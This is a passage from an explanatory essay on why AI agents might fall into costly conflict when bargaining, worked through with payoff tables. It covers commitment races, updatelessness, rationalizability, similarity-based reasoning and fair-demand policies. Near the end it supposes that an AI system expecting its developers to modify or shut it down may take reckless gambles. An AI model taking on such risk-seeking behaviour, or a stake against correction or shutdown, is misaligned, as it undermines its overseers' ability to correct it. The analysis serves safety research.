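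An inspection would not settle a disagreement between agents that interpret the same evidence differently. Without a history of conflict to bring their estimates together, they might let a simulated fight decide the dispute. But they would first have to agree that the simulation was accurate, and their priors could differ about that too.

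## Committing to a demand before knowing the other side's

Suppose two AI agents have overcome all of these obstacles. Each can prove its strength, they agree on the odds and costs of a fight, and any promise either makes is binding and visible to the other. Neither private information nor an inability to commit to peace can then cause a fight, but the agents can still end up in one if each commits to a demand before knowing the other's, as in the 80/20 game.

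More credible commitments would not remove this cause of conflict, and Clifton warns that a greater ability to commit could even increase the risk of such clashes. Agents that cannot bind themselves can still back down when they discover that their demands are incompatible.

### Commitment as bargaining power

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." At almost any terms within the bargaining range, at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it. A bargainer might therefore want to give up its freedom to back down, so that the other side must either accept its terms or get no deal.

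His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, the house sells for that amount. The seller can undermine this commitment, however, by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet.

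Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour may stir up their members to insist on $2, to show management that the leaders would lose their posts if they accepted less. American negotiators similarly gain a firm position when a law limits what they can concede and Congress will not meet in time to change it. Schelling warned that all such tactics can commit a negotiator to a demand that the other side is unable to meet.

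He then imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know each other's limits, whoever first makes an offer with those words wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it, and takes it. There is no conflict. But suppose the two sides must bargain by letter, and an offer binds its author from the moment of signing. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, which commits them to incompatible positions. Neither side doubts that the other's commitment is genuine, but they learn of it too late to avoid a stalemate.

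Schelling also saw that ignorance can be an advantage. If everyone knows that one side cannot receive letters, the other side cannot deter it by committing first. Only the reachable side can then prevent a stalemate, by not committing to a demand.

### Models of incompatible commitments

Crawford built a formal model of this in 1982. In the model, a party that backs down from an announced demand may suffer a loss, and only that party knows how large the loss would be. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarizes Crawford's result that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it when a large loss from backing down is unlikely.

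A simplified calculation shows why the risk is hardest to avoid when commitments rarely hold. Two agents are dividing 100 units, and each agent's attempt to commit holds with probability q, independently of the other's. If only one attempt holds, the other agent gives way. If neither holds, they split the units equally. If both hold and the demands clash, both get nothing. Suppose each agent expects the other to demand 50. Compared with demanding 50, demanding everything gains an agent 50 if only its own commitment holds (probability q(1 − q)) and loses it 50 if both hold (probability q²). Demanding everything is therefore better on average whenever q is below one half. Moderate demands are then unstable because the other side will probably be able to back down.

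In 2008, the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen added an option to wait instead of committing. According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), the model's only equilibrium has both sides trying to commit to the entire prize. In the simplified example, suppose q is 0.9 and the other agent is trying to commit to everything. An agent that waits gets 50 if that attempt fails and nothing if it holds, for an average of 5. An agent that also tries to commit to everything averages 9.5, because it wins the whole prize if only its own attempt holds, and if the other's attempt holds, it would have got nothing by waiting anyway. Both therefore try, and they clash 81% of the time.

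In other models, the clash ends after a costly delay. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), negotiators begin with incompatible commitments that lapse at random, and they agree when one lapses. The terms are more equal if commitments lapse faster. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2024), the parties either agree at once or make incompatible demands and then pay a cost to concede. The risk also depends on how many parties must consent. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any share below some minimum. Every equilibrium is efficient if a majority can decide. If the decision must be unanimous, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only when the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind.

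Perfectly credible commitments need not lead to conflict. Chlaß and Miettinen note that when everyone knows the costs of backing down and there is no randomness, commitment typically changes only who gets what. They also cite proofs that if commitments are free, permanent and certain to succeed, any equilibrium of the original bargaining game remains available. Agents with perfect commitment therefore have a peaceful equilibrium if the original game had one. But they may have many, each with a different division, and an agent can't learn from these proofs which one the other is aiming for.

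### When a high demand is worth the risk

The 80/20 game isolates this uncertainty. Let y be the probability that an agent assigns to the other demanding low. Its two options are then worth:

- high demand: 80y + 5(1 − y) = 5 + 75y
- low demand: 50y + 20(1 − y) = 20 + 30y

The high demand is better when 45y is greater than 15, or y is above 1/3. Demanding high can therefore be an agent's best choice even when it thinks the other agent is more likely than not to demand high too.

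The high demand is worth more than a binding equal split when y is above a second threshold, 0.6. Between 1/3 and 0.6, as at 0.5, both agents would sign the contract but will clash without it. If both put y above 0.6, each expects more than half, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both. This resembles mutual optimism about a war, except that each agent is optimistic that the other will give way.

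Both thresholds rise as a clash becomes more destructive. If a clash leaves each agent with k units instead of 5, the high demand is better than the low one when y is above (20 − k)/(50 − k), and it is worth more than an equal split when y is above (50 − k)/(80 − k).

| Each agent's payoff from a clash | High demand beats low demand if y is above | High demand beats a certain 50 if y is above |
|---|---|---|
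| 5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| −100 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| −1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

If each agent loses 100 units in a clash, an agent has to be at least 80% sure that the other will yield before it makes the high demand. This threshold approaches 100% as the loss grows but never reaches it, so a sufficiently confident agent will still find the high demand worthwhile. The prospect of destructive conflict therefore deters uncertain agents much more than confident ones.

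Agents can clash without mistaken beliefs, unlike in the basic game. If an agent thinks the other has exactly a 1/3 chance of demanding low, either demand is worth 30 to it, so it has no reason to prefer one. If both think this and each demands high two thirds of the time, both are right, and they clash in four cases out of nine. When a clash costs 100, each demands high one fifth of the time, and they clash in one case out of 25. The expected loss falls from 40 units to 12, even though each clash is much worse.

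### Bargaining in two phases

An agent in the 80/20 game can only pick a number, but AI agents might be able to commit to whole procedures and inspect each other's procedures. DiGiovanni described such a setting in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), where two agents, Alice and Bob, compete for a resource such as computing power. He assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information in Fearon's sense.

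Each agent eventually settles on a program, a complete bargaining procedure that can take the other agent's program as input. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it might insist on at least half and fight if he refuses. Because commitments can be conditional in this way, an agent doesn't have to choose between making a rigid demand and surrendering to whoever commits first.

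The model divides events at a time T, when both agents first know exactly which program the other has committed to. After T, the agents exchange demands and state what they will do if they fail to agree, anything from leaving the resource alone to fighting. They either reach compatible demands and divide the resource, or lock in incompatible ones and carry out their stated policies.

Before T, each agent can do several things:

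- **Commit to part of a program.** Alice can promise never to accept less than half and leave the rest open. She can also hand her later decisions to a successor system, or adopt a particular theory of how to make decisions.
- **Open or close information channels.** A channel, such as a server that both agents trust, tells an agent whether the other has made a credible commitment.
- **Prepare.** An agent can think longer or develop better ways to commit and to control what it learns.

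T depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's, so an agent can postpone it by delaying or refusing to look. The agents need not commit simultaneously, and DiGiovanni does not assume that they predict each other correctly.

Alice might close a channel if she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet credibly commit to it. Before she can, Bob could commit to a high demand that her program would reject, but he would want to only if he expected that to influence her. She closes the channel to try to show him that his commitment can't influence her. This is Schelling's unreachable bargainer again, with the same danger, because Bob may close his own channel for the same reason.

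### Why an agent might not look

Bob could avoid a clash by inspecting Alice's program before choosing his own, then picking a demand that fits hers. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why Bob might decline to inspect it.

If Bob accesses the server before locking in his own program, he probably wants to adapt to what he finds, and an agent that adapts is more likely to concede. Alice therefore has a reason to include a clause in her program that demands more from agents that looked first. If her program can't include such a clause, she can get the same effect by waiting until she sees Bob access the server and then locking in a high demand. Bob can foresee that looking would avoid a fight but probably get him a worse deal, so he might choose not to look and risk a fight for the chance of a better one.

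In the 80/20 game, suppose Bob thinks there is an even chance that Alice's program demands low from an agent that hasn't looked, whether or not it contains the clause. Without looking, his best option is to demand high, for an expected payoff of 42.5. If her program lacks the clause, he should look, because he can then demand 80 when she demands 20 and 20 when she demands 80, for an average of 50. If it has the clause, looking gets him 20. With probability z of the clause, looking has an expected payoff of 50 − 30z, so Bob should look only if z is below one quarter.

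Information normally can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it, but it can hurt Bob because Alice can tell that he has it and respond to that.

Bob might try to get the same protection without first looking at Alice's choice, by using a program that demands 80 but drops to 20 if the two demands clash. Against an opponent whose demand is fixed, this program does at least as well as always demanding 80 or always demanding 20. But Alice can anticipate this too, and her program can demand more from any program that lowers its demand after a clash.

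Bob has gained little from conditional demands, because the payoffs are exactly those of the original game, with "yield" in place of "demand low." When a yielding program meets one that firmly demands 80, the yielding program gets 20 and the firm one gets 80. Two yielding programs both drop their demands and get 50 each, while two firm programs fight and get 5 each. The agents now choose between programs instead of demands, but if Bob thinks Alice's program will yield with a probability above 1/3, he has the same reason as before to be firm.

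This objection applies to programs that lower their demands whenever they clash with the other side's, but not to certain renegotiation programs, which are designed not to adjust for an opponent that raised its demand to exploit them.

Whether Bob should ignore a piece of information about Alice depends on how he expects her to treat agents that respond to it. She gains by raising her demand against an agent that adapts to her demands, but she may have no such reason to penalize one that responds to a mutually beneficial offer. DiGiovanni criticizes the shortcut of saying that Bob wants to "move first" or avoid exploitation, because this would suggest that he should ignore even such an offer.

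### Commitment races and updatelessness

If a visible commitment forces the other side to adapt, each agent also has a reason to commit first. Writers on conflict between AI systems call this a commitment race. An agent in a hurry might commit before thinking through how the other could respond, or before considering a division that both would have found fair. Partial commitments could reduce this danger, since an agent can promise early on to refuse very low offers and work out the rest later. Bob's reason not to inspect the other side's commitment, however, would remain even if he had unlimited time.

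One proposed solution to commitment races is for agents to be updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received its current information, even if that information makes another action look better. Suppose Alice learns that Bob has committed to demanding 80. An ordinary agent would accept 20, since the alternative is 5. An updateless Alice follows the policy that looked best before she knew his demand. If she thinks Bob would have demanded 80 only from an agent he expected to give way, that policy may be to refuse. She can then act as though she had committed in advance, without having to rush to commit first.

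In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent commitments that are foolish even by the agent's own standards. Suppose Alice would have clashed with Bob only because she had overlooked an impartial way to divide the resource. If she is updateless and open to new ideas, she can adopt that division when it comes up. He thinks two updateless agents would still face the deeper problem. Each avoids basing its demand on the other's, because doing so would weaken its position. Even with full access to each other's commitments, they might act as if they had seen nothing, which puts them back in simultaneous Chicken. Each then chooses based on its prior expectations of the other, and the two may have started with different expectations.

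Updatelessness may also be hard to achieve. Responding to new information works well in most decisions, so an agent would have to override a strong default in the one case where it mattered. It would need to work out afterwards what its best policy would have been. Other agents would also have to believe that it was updateless, which DiGiovanni considers a big assumption.

### What the argument depends on

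The case against looking depends on Alice expecting inspectors to give way. But an inspector might already have committed to a high demand and be looking for some other reason. Suppose that with probability c, an inspector adapts to what he sees, demanding high if Alice demands low and giving way if she demands high. Otherwise he demands high whatever she does. Alice gets 20 from either kind by demanding low. Demanding high gets her 80 from the first kind and 5 from the second, for an average of 5 + 75c, which is more than 20 if c is above one fifth. This condition is easy to meet, because an agent that had already fixed its demand would usually have less reason to look.

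If each agent loses 100 in a clash, Alice needs to be much more confident that an inspector will adapt, more than two thirds sure. If inspectors could credibly bind themselves to reject any demand that punished them for looking, she might not be sure enough, and Bob could then look safely. But he would have to make that commitment before he looked, while still unsure what Alice had committed to.

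Alice must also be able to tell whether Bob looked at her program, or whether his program adapts to hers. If he could read her program without leaving a trace, and his own program didn't reveal that he had, she couldn't react. Agents that can verify each other's commitments thoroughly might therefore be better at penalizing an opponent that adapts.

DiGiovanni aims to explain how attempts to guarantee compatible demands can fail, and says that the stronger claims, that miscoordination is inevitable or that it is rational, both seem false. Even where all these conditions hold, whether Bob looks depends on what he wants, how much risk he tolerates and what he expects from a fight. If only one agent declines to look, the other can adapt, so they can still avoid a clash.

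The two-demand game also leaves out demanding exactly half, which many agents would find the most natural option. Under the same rules, an agent that demands 50 gets 65 against a demand of 20, because the agents split the remaining 30 units evenly. It gets 50 against another demand of 50, and 5 against a demand of 80.

An agent should then prefer 80 to 50 only if it thinks the other is more than three times as likely to demand 20 as to demand 50. It should prefer 20 to 50 only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to demand 80. The moderate demand is therefore best for a wide range of beliefs, which supports DiGiovanni's view that aggressive demands will not be the norm. The risk of conflict remains, however, because an agent that demands 50 still fights one that demands 80, and the agent demanding 80 may have expected few opponents to insist on half.

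Clashing commitments also need not destroy the whole prize. A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested that agents could commit to punishments that grow with the overlap between their demands. If both insist on 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys a further half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The total loss is three times the overlap, so a small overlap destroys little. Two demands of 80% overlap by 60 points and would still destroy the whole prize.

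People who can commit to a demand do not always use that power aggressively. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Germany divide 12 euros in pairs over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. In one version of the game, both players simultaneously chose a minimum share that they could not later reduce. If the minimums clashed, one player got 2 euros and the other got nothing. Both players tended to commit to an even split, and by the late rounds pairs wasted almost no money. This differed from the result implied by a standard argument that eliminates inferior strategies, in which the player who would get nothing in a clash insists on 10 euros and gets it. In the same kind of game without commitments, bargaining still failed often.

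These students could bind themselves completely without seeing the other's choice, and they mostly avoided the clash that this makes possible. But they also had an obvious equal division to aim for, learned the result after every round, and came from one student population. Two AI agents meeting for the first time in a high-stakes dispute might have none of these advantages.

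## Whether capable agents would predict each other well enough

The most serious objection to the idea that capable agents might fight is that they might be able to work out each other's demands by reasoning, without practice or a shared background. An agent that foresaw a demand of 80 would demand 20, and the two would not clash. Defenders of this objection argue that rational agents play equilibrium strategies, that similar agents choose alike, or that any sensible agent would insist on a fair share.

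### Rational agents and Nash equilibrium

Standard game theory predicts that rational agents will play a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best reply to what the other actually does. In the 80/20 game, one agent demanding high and the other demanding low is an equilibrium. Agents in such an equilibrium would not fight, but each would rather be the one that gets 80. If each aims for the equilibrium it prefers, both demand high, which is not an equilibrium. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023), raised a related problem with his guest, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, as one reason to think game theory a little overrated: when a game has several equilibria, knowing that the players will be in one of them is less help in predicting what they will do.

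Two economists independently asked what rationality alone implies about how agents play a game. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argued that when an agent has to choose without knowing the other's choice, its choice is rational if a consistent set of beliefs can justify it, even if another choice would have turned out better. He assumed it is common knowledge that each agent maximizes expected utility given its beliefs about the other. A strategy is then rationalizable if an agent can justify it by a belief about what the other will do, justify the other's action by a belief the other might hold, and so on without end.

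A high demand in the 80/20 game passes this test:

- A demands high because it expects B to demand low.
- A expects B to demand low because it thinks B expects A to demand high.
- A thinks B expects this because it thinks B knows that A expects B to demand low, and the reasoning repeats from there.

B can hold the same beliefs with the roles reversed. The two agents then clash, even though each treats the other as rational at every step. Each is wrong about what the other expects, and knowing that the other is rational could not have corrected the mistake.

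Rationalizability rules out some strategies. Asheim and Dufwenberg describe rationalizable strategies as those that survive the repeated elimination of strongly dominated ones. A strategy is strongly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other agent does. If an agent could also demand 10 units, it would get 45 against a low demand and 15 against a high one, whereas a low demand would get it 50 and 20, so no rational agent would demand 10. A high demand survives, however bad a clash would be, because it is the best reply to a low one.

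Pearce (1984) pointed out in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* that an agent can deduce another's choice by imagining itself in the other's position only if the other has a single rational choice. The usual argument for equilibrium depends on this deduction. If the other agent could reasonably do several things, the two agents' expectations may not match. Pearce was interested in situations without precedent, such as a nuclear war between superpowers, where agents cannot use custom to predict which reasonable choice the other will make.

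Agents that knew each other's beliefs could predict each other better. If A knew that B put the chance of A demanding low at 0.5, A could work out that B would demand high, and would demand low itself. But if B learned the same about A, B would demand low too, and both predictions would be wrong again, though this time without causing conflict. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whom DiGiovanni quotes, thought it implausible to assume that agents' beliefs about each other's strategies are common knowledge. Aumann's theorem does not justify this assumption, because it applies only to estimates that are already common knowledge.

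Talking beforehand is a more practical remedy. Bernheim accepted that agents who agree on an equilibrium will probably keep to it even if nothing binds them, because each expects the other to keep to it and so has no reason to deviate. He also noted that reaching the agreement is presumably a game of its own, so the argument may assume what it sets out to prove. In the 80/20 game, the agents would have to agree on who gets 80, which is what they are bargaining over.

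The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described an alternative to equilibrium in 1996, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). In his view, decisions that involve other agents need no special concept of rationality. An agent has beliefs about what others will do, just as it has beliefs about natural disasters and other "facts about an uncertain world". Others' preferences matter to the agent only because they help it predict what others will do. An agent in the 80/20 game would then estimate the probability y that the other will demand low, and demand high if y is above 1/3, but it would still need a basis for that estimate.

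DiGiovanni recommends this approach for AI bargaining. He accepts that agents can be uncertain about each other and still end up in equilibrium, but he sees no general reason to expect it, particularly when each has an incentive to remain uninformed about the other's commitment. A common refinement, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, lets agents be uncertain about each other's private information but assumes that each knows how the other's choice depends on that information. It therefore leaves out uncertainty about which strategy the other has chosen. However, DiGiovanni's approach gives few definite predictions until someone specifies which beliefs the agents are likely to hold.

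### Learning from past behavior

Agents that have dealt with each other before have some evidence about y. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeat the same game forever, each starting with beliefs about the others' strategies and updating them correctly as play goes on. It proves that if those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players really use, each player eventually predicts future play accurately. If the players also know their own payoffs and maximize them given their beliefs, they eventually play an equilibrium of the repeated game, or something close to one.

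Compatibility means roughly that no player has ruled out anything that the true strategies might produce. Two reasonable-looking agents can violate this condition in the 80/20 game. Suppose each believes there is a 0.6 chance that the other always demands low and a 0.4 chance that it always demands high. Both demand high in the first round and clash. Each concludes that the other always demands high, so both demand low in the second round. Neither had given any probability to an opponent that demands high and then low, so neither can use Bayes' rule to predict the third round.

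Even when the condition holds, Kalai and Lehrer's result concerns the long run, and two agents can clash many times before they learn to predict each other. If the first clash is a war that destroys one of them, they never get the chance to learn. An equilibrium also doesn't have to be peaceful. If the agents repeat the equilibrium in which each demands high two thirds of the time, both can predict the odds perfectly, yet they clash in four rounds out of nine on average, however long they play. In some very simple games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately.

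Bernheim doubted that repetition justifies equilibrium in a single game. Nothing connects one round to the next if the players do not know they are repeating the game, and if they do know, they are playing a larger game. For example, an agent in a series of 80/20 games might accept a clash in an early round to look stubborn in later ones, even though this would be a poor choice in a single game.

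An agent's record in small disputes may not predict what it will do in large ones. Suppose Bob has given way in 70 of 100 small disputes. If Alice puts y, the probability that he gives way, at 0.7 in a much larger dispute, she expects 57.5 from a high demand and 41 from a low one. But Bob may have given way because little was at stake, or because some authority would have stopped the dispute from escalating. If the true probability in the larger dispute is 0.2, a high demand is worth only 20 to her, less than the 26 from a low one.

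DiGiovanni adds that Bob based those past decisions on his beliefs about how others reason, and has presumably revised these beliefs since, partly by trying to make forecasts like Alice's. If so, Alice has learned from cases that differ from the one she now faces, a problem machine learning researchers call distributional shift. More computing power would help Alice draw conclusions from Bob's record, but the record may support several different conclusions.

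This is a good argument against expecting precise forecasts, but agents can avoid a clash without them. Alice needs only enough evidence to put y below 1/3, and only one of the two agents needs to reach such an estimate. A record of stubbornness on either side could therefore prevent a clash, even if it were a poor guide to the exact probability. The risk of a clash is greatest when both agents have a record of giving way.

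### Similar agents and similar choices

An agent might be able to predict its opponent by looking at itself. The clearest case is two copies of the same AI system in the same situation, which will make the same demand. They can still clash, because if each puts y at 0.5, both will demand high. Similarity helps only if the agents take it into account. A copy that reasons "whatever I demand, the other will demand too" expects 50 each if it demands low and 5 each if it demands high, so it demands low.

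Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause, and one copy's demand does not cause the other's. Writers on AI use the term "acausal" for decision theories under which an agent also considers what its choice implies about the choices of agents that reason as it does. The optimistic argument is that nearly all agents capable enough for high-stakes bargaining will adopt an acausal theory and reason in the same way, so they will all make fair demands.

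DiGiovanni replies that two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, the whole process that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice. They may model the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. They may also start with different evidence. For example, two agents might use the same theory and both put y at 0.5, but one expects a clash to leave it with 5 units and the other expects to lose 100. The first values a high demand at 42.5 and makes it, while the second values it at −10 and makes a low demand.

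In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that the best bargaining procedure depends on whom an agent meets. Very capable agents therefore might not converge on a single procedure, though they would for problems in engineering or mathematics. An agent whose past opponents gave way 60% of the time would have averaged 50 units from high demands and 38 from low ones. If they gave way only 20% of the time, it would have averaged 20 from high demands and 26 from low ones. Both agents could have learned flawlessly and still formed opposite habits. Agents may also enter high-stakes disputes long before they are capable enough to have fully converged.

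The agents do not need to be identical, however. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability s that Bob's procedure is close enough to hers for him to make the same demand as she does, whichever that is. Otherwise, his choice is independent of hers, and he demands low with probability y. If she takes the similarity into account, her options are worth:

- high demand: 5 + 75y(1 − s)
- low demand: 20 + 30y + 30s(1 − y)

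The low demand is better when s is above (3y − 1)/(3y + 2). At y = 0.5, this threshold is 1/7, so a 15% chance that Bob will match her choice is enough to make Alice demand low. Even if she were certain that an independent Bob would give way, a chance of matching just above 40% would be enough. If each agent lost 100 units in a clash, that 40% threshold would fall to about 17%.

These requirements are modest, which is the best support for this version of the objection. DiGiovanni thinks there would realistically be several clusters of rational agents, whose members could predict each other but not agents in other clusters. With five equally common clusters, Alice would have a 20% chance of meeting a member of her own, and at y = 0.5 she would demand low. With ten, the chance would fall to 10% and she would demand high.

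Bernheim made a similar point with Schelling's puzzle of two people who must meet in New York without arranging a place. Two locals tend to choose Grand Central Station, and two tourists tend to choose the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place is the obvious choice, even though both people are good at the game. Their problem is still easier than a dispute over who gets 80, because both want to meet.

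The calculation also depends on what Alice learns from her own choice. Suppose training has made two AI systems either both aggressive or both mild. Their demands will be correlated, but if Alice can already tell that she is aggressive, she knows that Bob probably is too, and choosing a low demand will not make him milder. Philosophers call this reasoning the Tickle Defense. DiGiovanni uses it against supposed everyday examples of acausal influence, such as a job candidate whose confidence affects both what she does and how the interviewer sees her.

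An agent might also want to break the correlation between its choice and the other agent's. If Alice is confident that Bob will make a low demand because he expects her to do the same, she gains 30 units if she can find a way to choose differently. Bob may anticipate this and be less willing to rely on their similarity. Actual copies in identical positions may have no way to break the correlation, but it is much less clear that agents that merely resemble each other could still rely on their similarity when both are trying to exploit it.

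### Demanding a fair share

Instead of predicting the other agent, an agent could give it a reason to be fair by demanding an equal share and refusing larger demands just often enough that the other agent doesn't gain by making them. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy and discusses it partly in response to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It resembles how people play the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. According to the reference article *Ultimatum Game*, people almost always accept an even split, and they reject lower offers more often as the offers shrink.

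In the 80/20 game, suppose Alice accepts a high demand with probability a and otherwise fights. Bob gets 80a + 5(1 − a) = 5 + 75a on average if he demands high, and 50 if he demands half. A high demand therefore gains him nothing if Alice accepts it at most 60% of the time. If Bob knows this and responds to it, he demands half, and they never fight.

The policy is more generous than a flat refusal because Alice sometimes accepts an unfair demand. But if Bob has already committed to demanding 80, they fight 40% of the time. Alice then expects 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 units, compared with 20 if she always gave way. She also needs some way to commit to the policy, because once Bob has made his demand, each refusal leaves her 15 units worse off than accepting.

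If a proportion q of opponents respond to the policy, Alice averages 50q + 14(1 − q) = 14 + 36q. If she accepted every demand, opponents that respond to her policy would also demand 80, and she would always get 20. So the Fair Policy is better than accepting every demand if more than one in six opponents respond to it. An agent can have good reason to adopt the policy even if it expects most opponents not to respond, and it will then fight many of those opponents.

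If Alice accepts high demands exactly 60% of the time, Bob breaks even by making one, so he should demand 80 if he thinks there is any chance that she will simply give way. A lower acceptance rate deters him better but leads to more fights if he is not deterred. The last column below gives the lowest probability Bob must assign to Alice following the policy for him to have no reason to demand 80, assuming that she would otherwise accept anything.

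| Alice accepts a demand of 80 | Bob's payoff from demanding 80 | Alice's payoff if he does | Chance of conflict if he does | Bob is deterred if his probability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 14 | 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 42.5 | 12.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 27.5 | 9.5 | 70% | 57% |
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 100% | 40% |

Even if Alice refuses every high demand, she cannot deter an opponent who thinks she is more than 60% likely to give way. She could deter him by proving her policy, but only if he looks at it before he commits.

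DiGiovanni's main objection to the Fair Policy is that it assumes Bob will respond. Alice does not choose her policy in response to Bob's, because she does not want him to exploit her, so she should not be very confident that he will choose his in response to hers. He may expect many agents to comply with an unconditional demand, and so ask for more. The alternative is to assume that nearly all capable agents will adopt the Fair Policy without seeing each other's commitments, which brings back the problem of whether their decision procedures would converge.

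A reader of DiGiovanni's post suggested that agents might avoid large demands for simpler reasons. An agent could inspect the other's source code and see that it would refuse them, or it could learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities were important. But he pointed out that an agent committed to a high demand can use the same argument, since its opponent can see that it won't back down. And if some agents have committed to high demands, strictly insisting on a fair share is risky.

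Agents may also disagree about what is fair. Suppose Alice thinks an equal split is fair and Bob, who contributed more to producing the 100 units, thinks he should get 60. If he demands 60, Alice has to refuse at least 18% of the time to make this no better for him than demanding 50. Neither is trying to exploit the other, yet they might fight in nearly one dispute out of five. Yudkowsky has proposed a procedure of gradual concessions for such cases.

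### Why most encounters might still be peaceful

DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. He attributes the wider appeal of fair demands to their symmetry, and notes that evolution tends to favor a preference for symmetric ideas of fairness.

Competition could favor fair agents too. Suppose 95% of agents demand half and accept a demand of 80 with probability 0.6, while the other 5% always demand 80 and never give way. When agents meet at random, the fair ones average 48.2 units and the aggressive ones 47.75. About 4% of encounters still end in conflict, nearly all between a fair agent and an aggressive one.

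But that advantage is fragile. An agent that demanded half but gave way to every demand of 80 would average 48.5 in the same population, because it would avoid fights and still benefit from other agents' refusals. If such agents became common, demanding 80 would be worthwhile again. Whether the population stays peaceful depends on what keeps agents willing to refuse when refusing leaves them worse off.

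In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider agents that can read each other's programs. They summarize a result that sufficiently transparent agents have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. The strategies they describe, which they call "plausibly individually incentivized," would guarantee each agent at least what it would get from the agreement it likes least, if every agent adopted them. In the 80/20 game, that would be 20 units instead of 5. The argument relies on assumptions about what the agents believe, but does not require them to predict each other's demands.

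When a reader asked why people should not leave such problems to the AI systems themselves, DiGiovanni replied that being good at other tasks, including cooperating toward a shared goal, does not imply being good at handling commitments under competitive pressure. Early systems might not be better at this than people who have specialized in it, and developers could build bad commitments into the systems before they were able to reconsider them. He also doubts that every capable agent would weigh the risks as people do. An agent with very different values might think the chance to get nearly everything is well worth a clash.

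## Preferences that make conflict worth risking

The agents in the 80/20 game have mostly valued every unit equally and not cared what the other agent got. With other preferences, a high demand can be worthwhile even when the other agent is unlikely to yield. An agent might like to gamble, lose little in a fight, want the other agent to do badly, or prefer endless fighting to accepting less than it asked for. These preferences change the game in different ways, though people loosely call them all extreme. Clifton calls preferences "conflict-prone" if they shrink the range of outcomes that agents prefer to conflict. A smaller range makes the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

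### Attitudes to risk

A high demand gets an agent 80 units instead of 50 if the other agent yields, and 5 instead of 20 if it doesn't. A risk-averse agent gets less utility from each extra unit than from the one before, so the possible drop from 20 to 5 matters more to it. A risk-seeking agent gets more utility from each extra unit than from the one before, so it gives more weight to the possible rise from 50 to 80.

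For example, if utility is the square of the number of units, the possible gain is 6,400 − 2,500 = 3,900 and the possible loss is 400 − 25 = 375. The high demand is then better if the probability y that the other agent demands low is above 375 / (375 + 3,900), or about 0.09.

| Utility of x units | Attitude to risk | High demand is better if y is above |
|---|---|---|
| √x | Risk-averse | 0.54 |
| x | Risk-neutral | 0.33 |
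| x² | Risk-seeking | 0.09 |

The risk-seeking agent therefore demands high even if it thinks the other agent will do the same nine times out of ten.

Risk-seeking agents can still prefer some agreements to fighting, so their preferences raise the danger of conflict only in combination with another obstacle to agreement. Suppose a fight destroys 20 of the 100 units and gives each agent an even chance of winning the other 80. If each agent's utility is the square of the units it receives, the fight is worth as much to it as a certain 56.6 units, and no fixed division of 100 units can give both agents that much. But both would rather toss a coin for all 100 units. They will fight only if something rules out the coin toss, such as having no way to enforce the result.

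In the 80/20 game, that obstacle is having to choose demands separately. At y = 0.5, an agent with squared utility values a high demand at 3,212.5 and an equal split at 2,500, so it would refuse the equal-split contract that a risk-neutral agent would sign. But it would sign a contract to toss a coin for everything, which it values at 5,000.

Fearon doubted that many leaders have been risk-seeking, since leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. He compared a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who would accept a series of gambles likely to destroy the state and its regime. He allowed that Hitler might be an exception. His argument is weaker for AI systems, because a system that expects its developers to modify it or shut it down may have little to preserve.

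Fearon also noted that an attitude to risk is always relative to some measure, such as money or territory. An agent with no taste for gambling may look risk-seeking because of what it wants the resources for. If its only project needs 60 units, then 50, 20 and 5 are equally useless to it, and it should demand high if there is any chance that the other agent will yield. If its project needs only 15 units, it should always demand low.

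### Making AI systems cautious about resources

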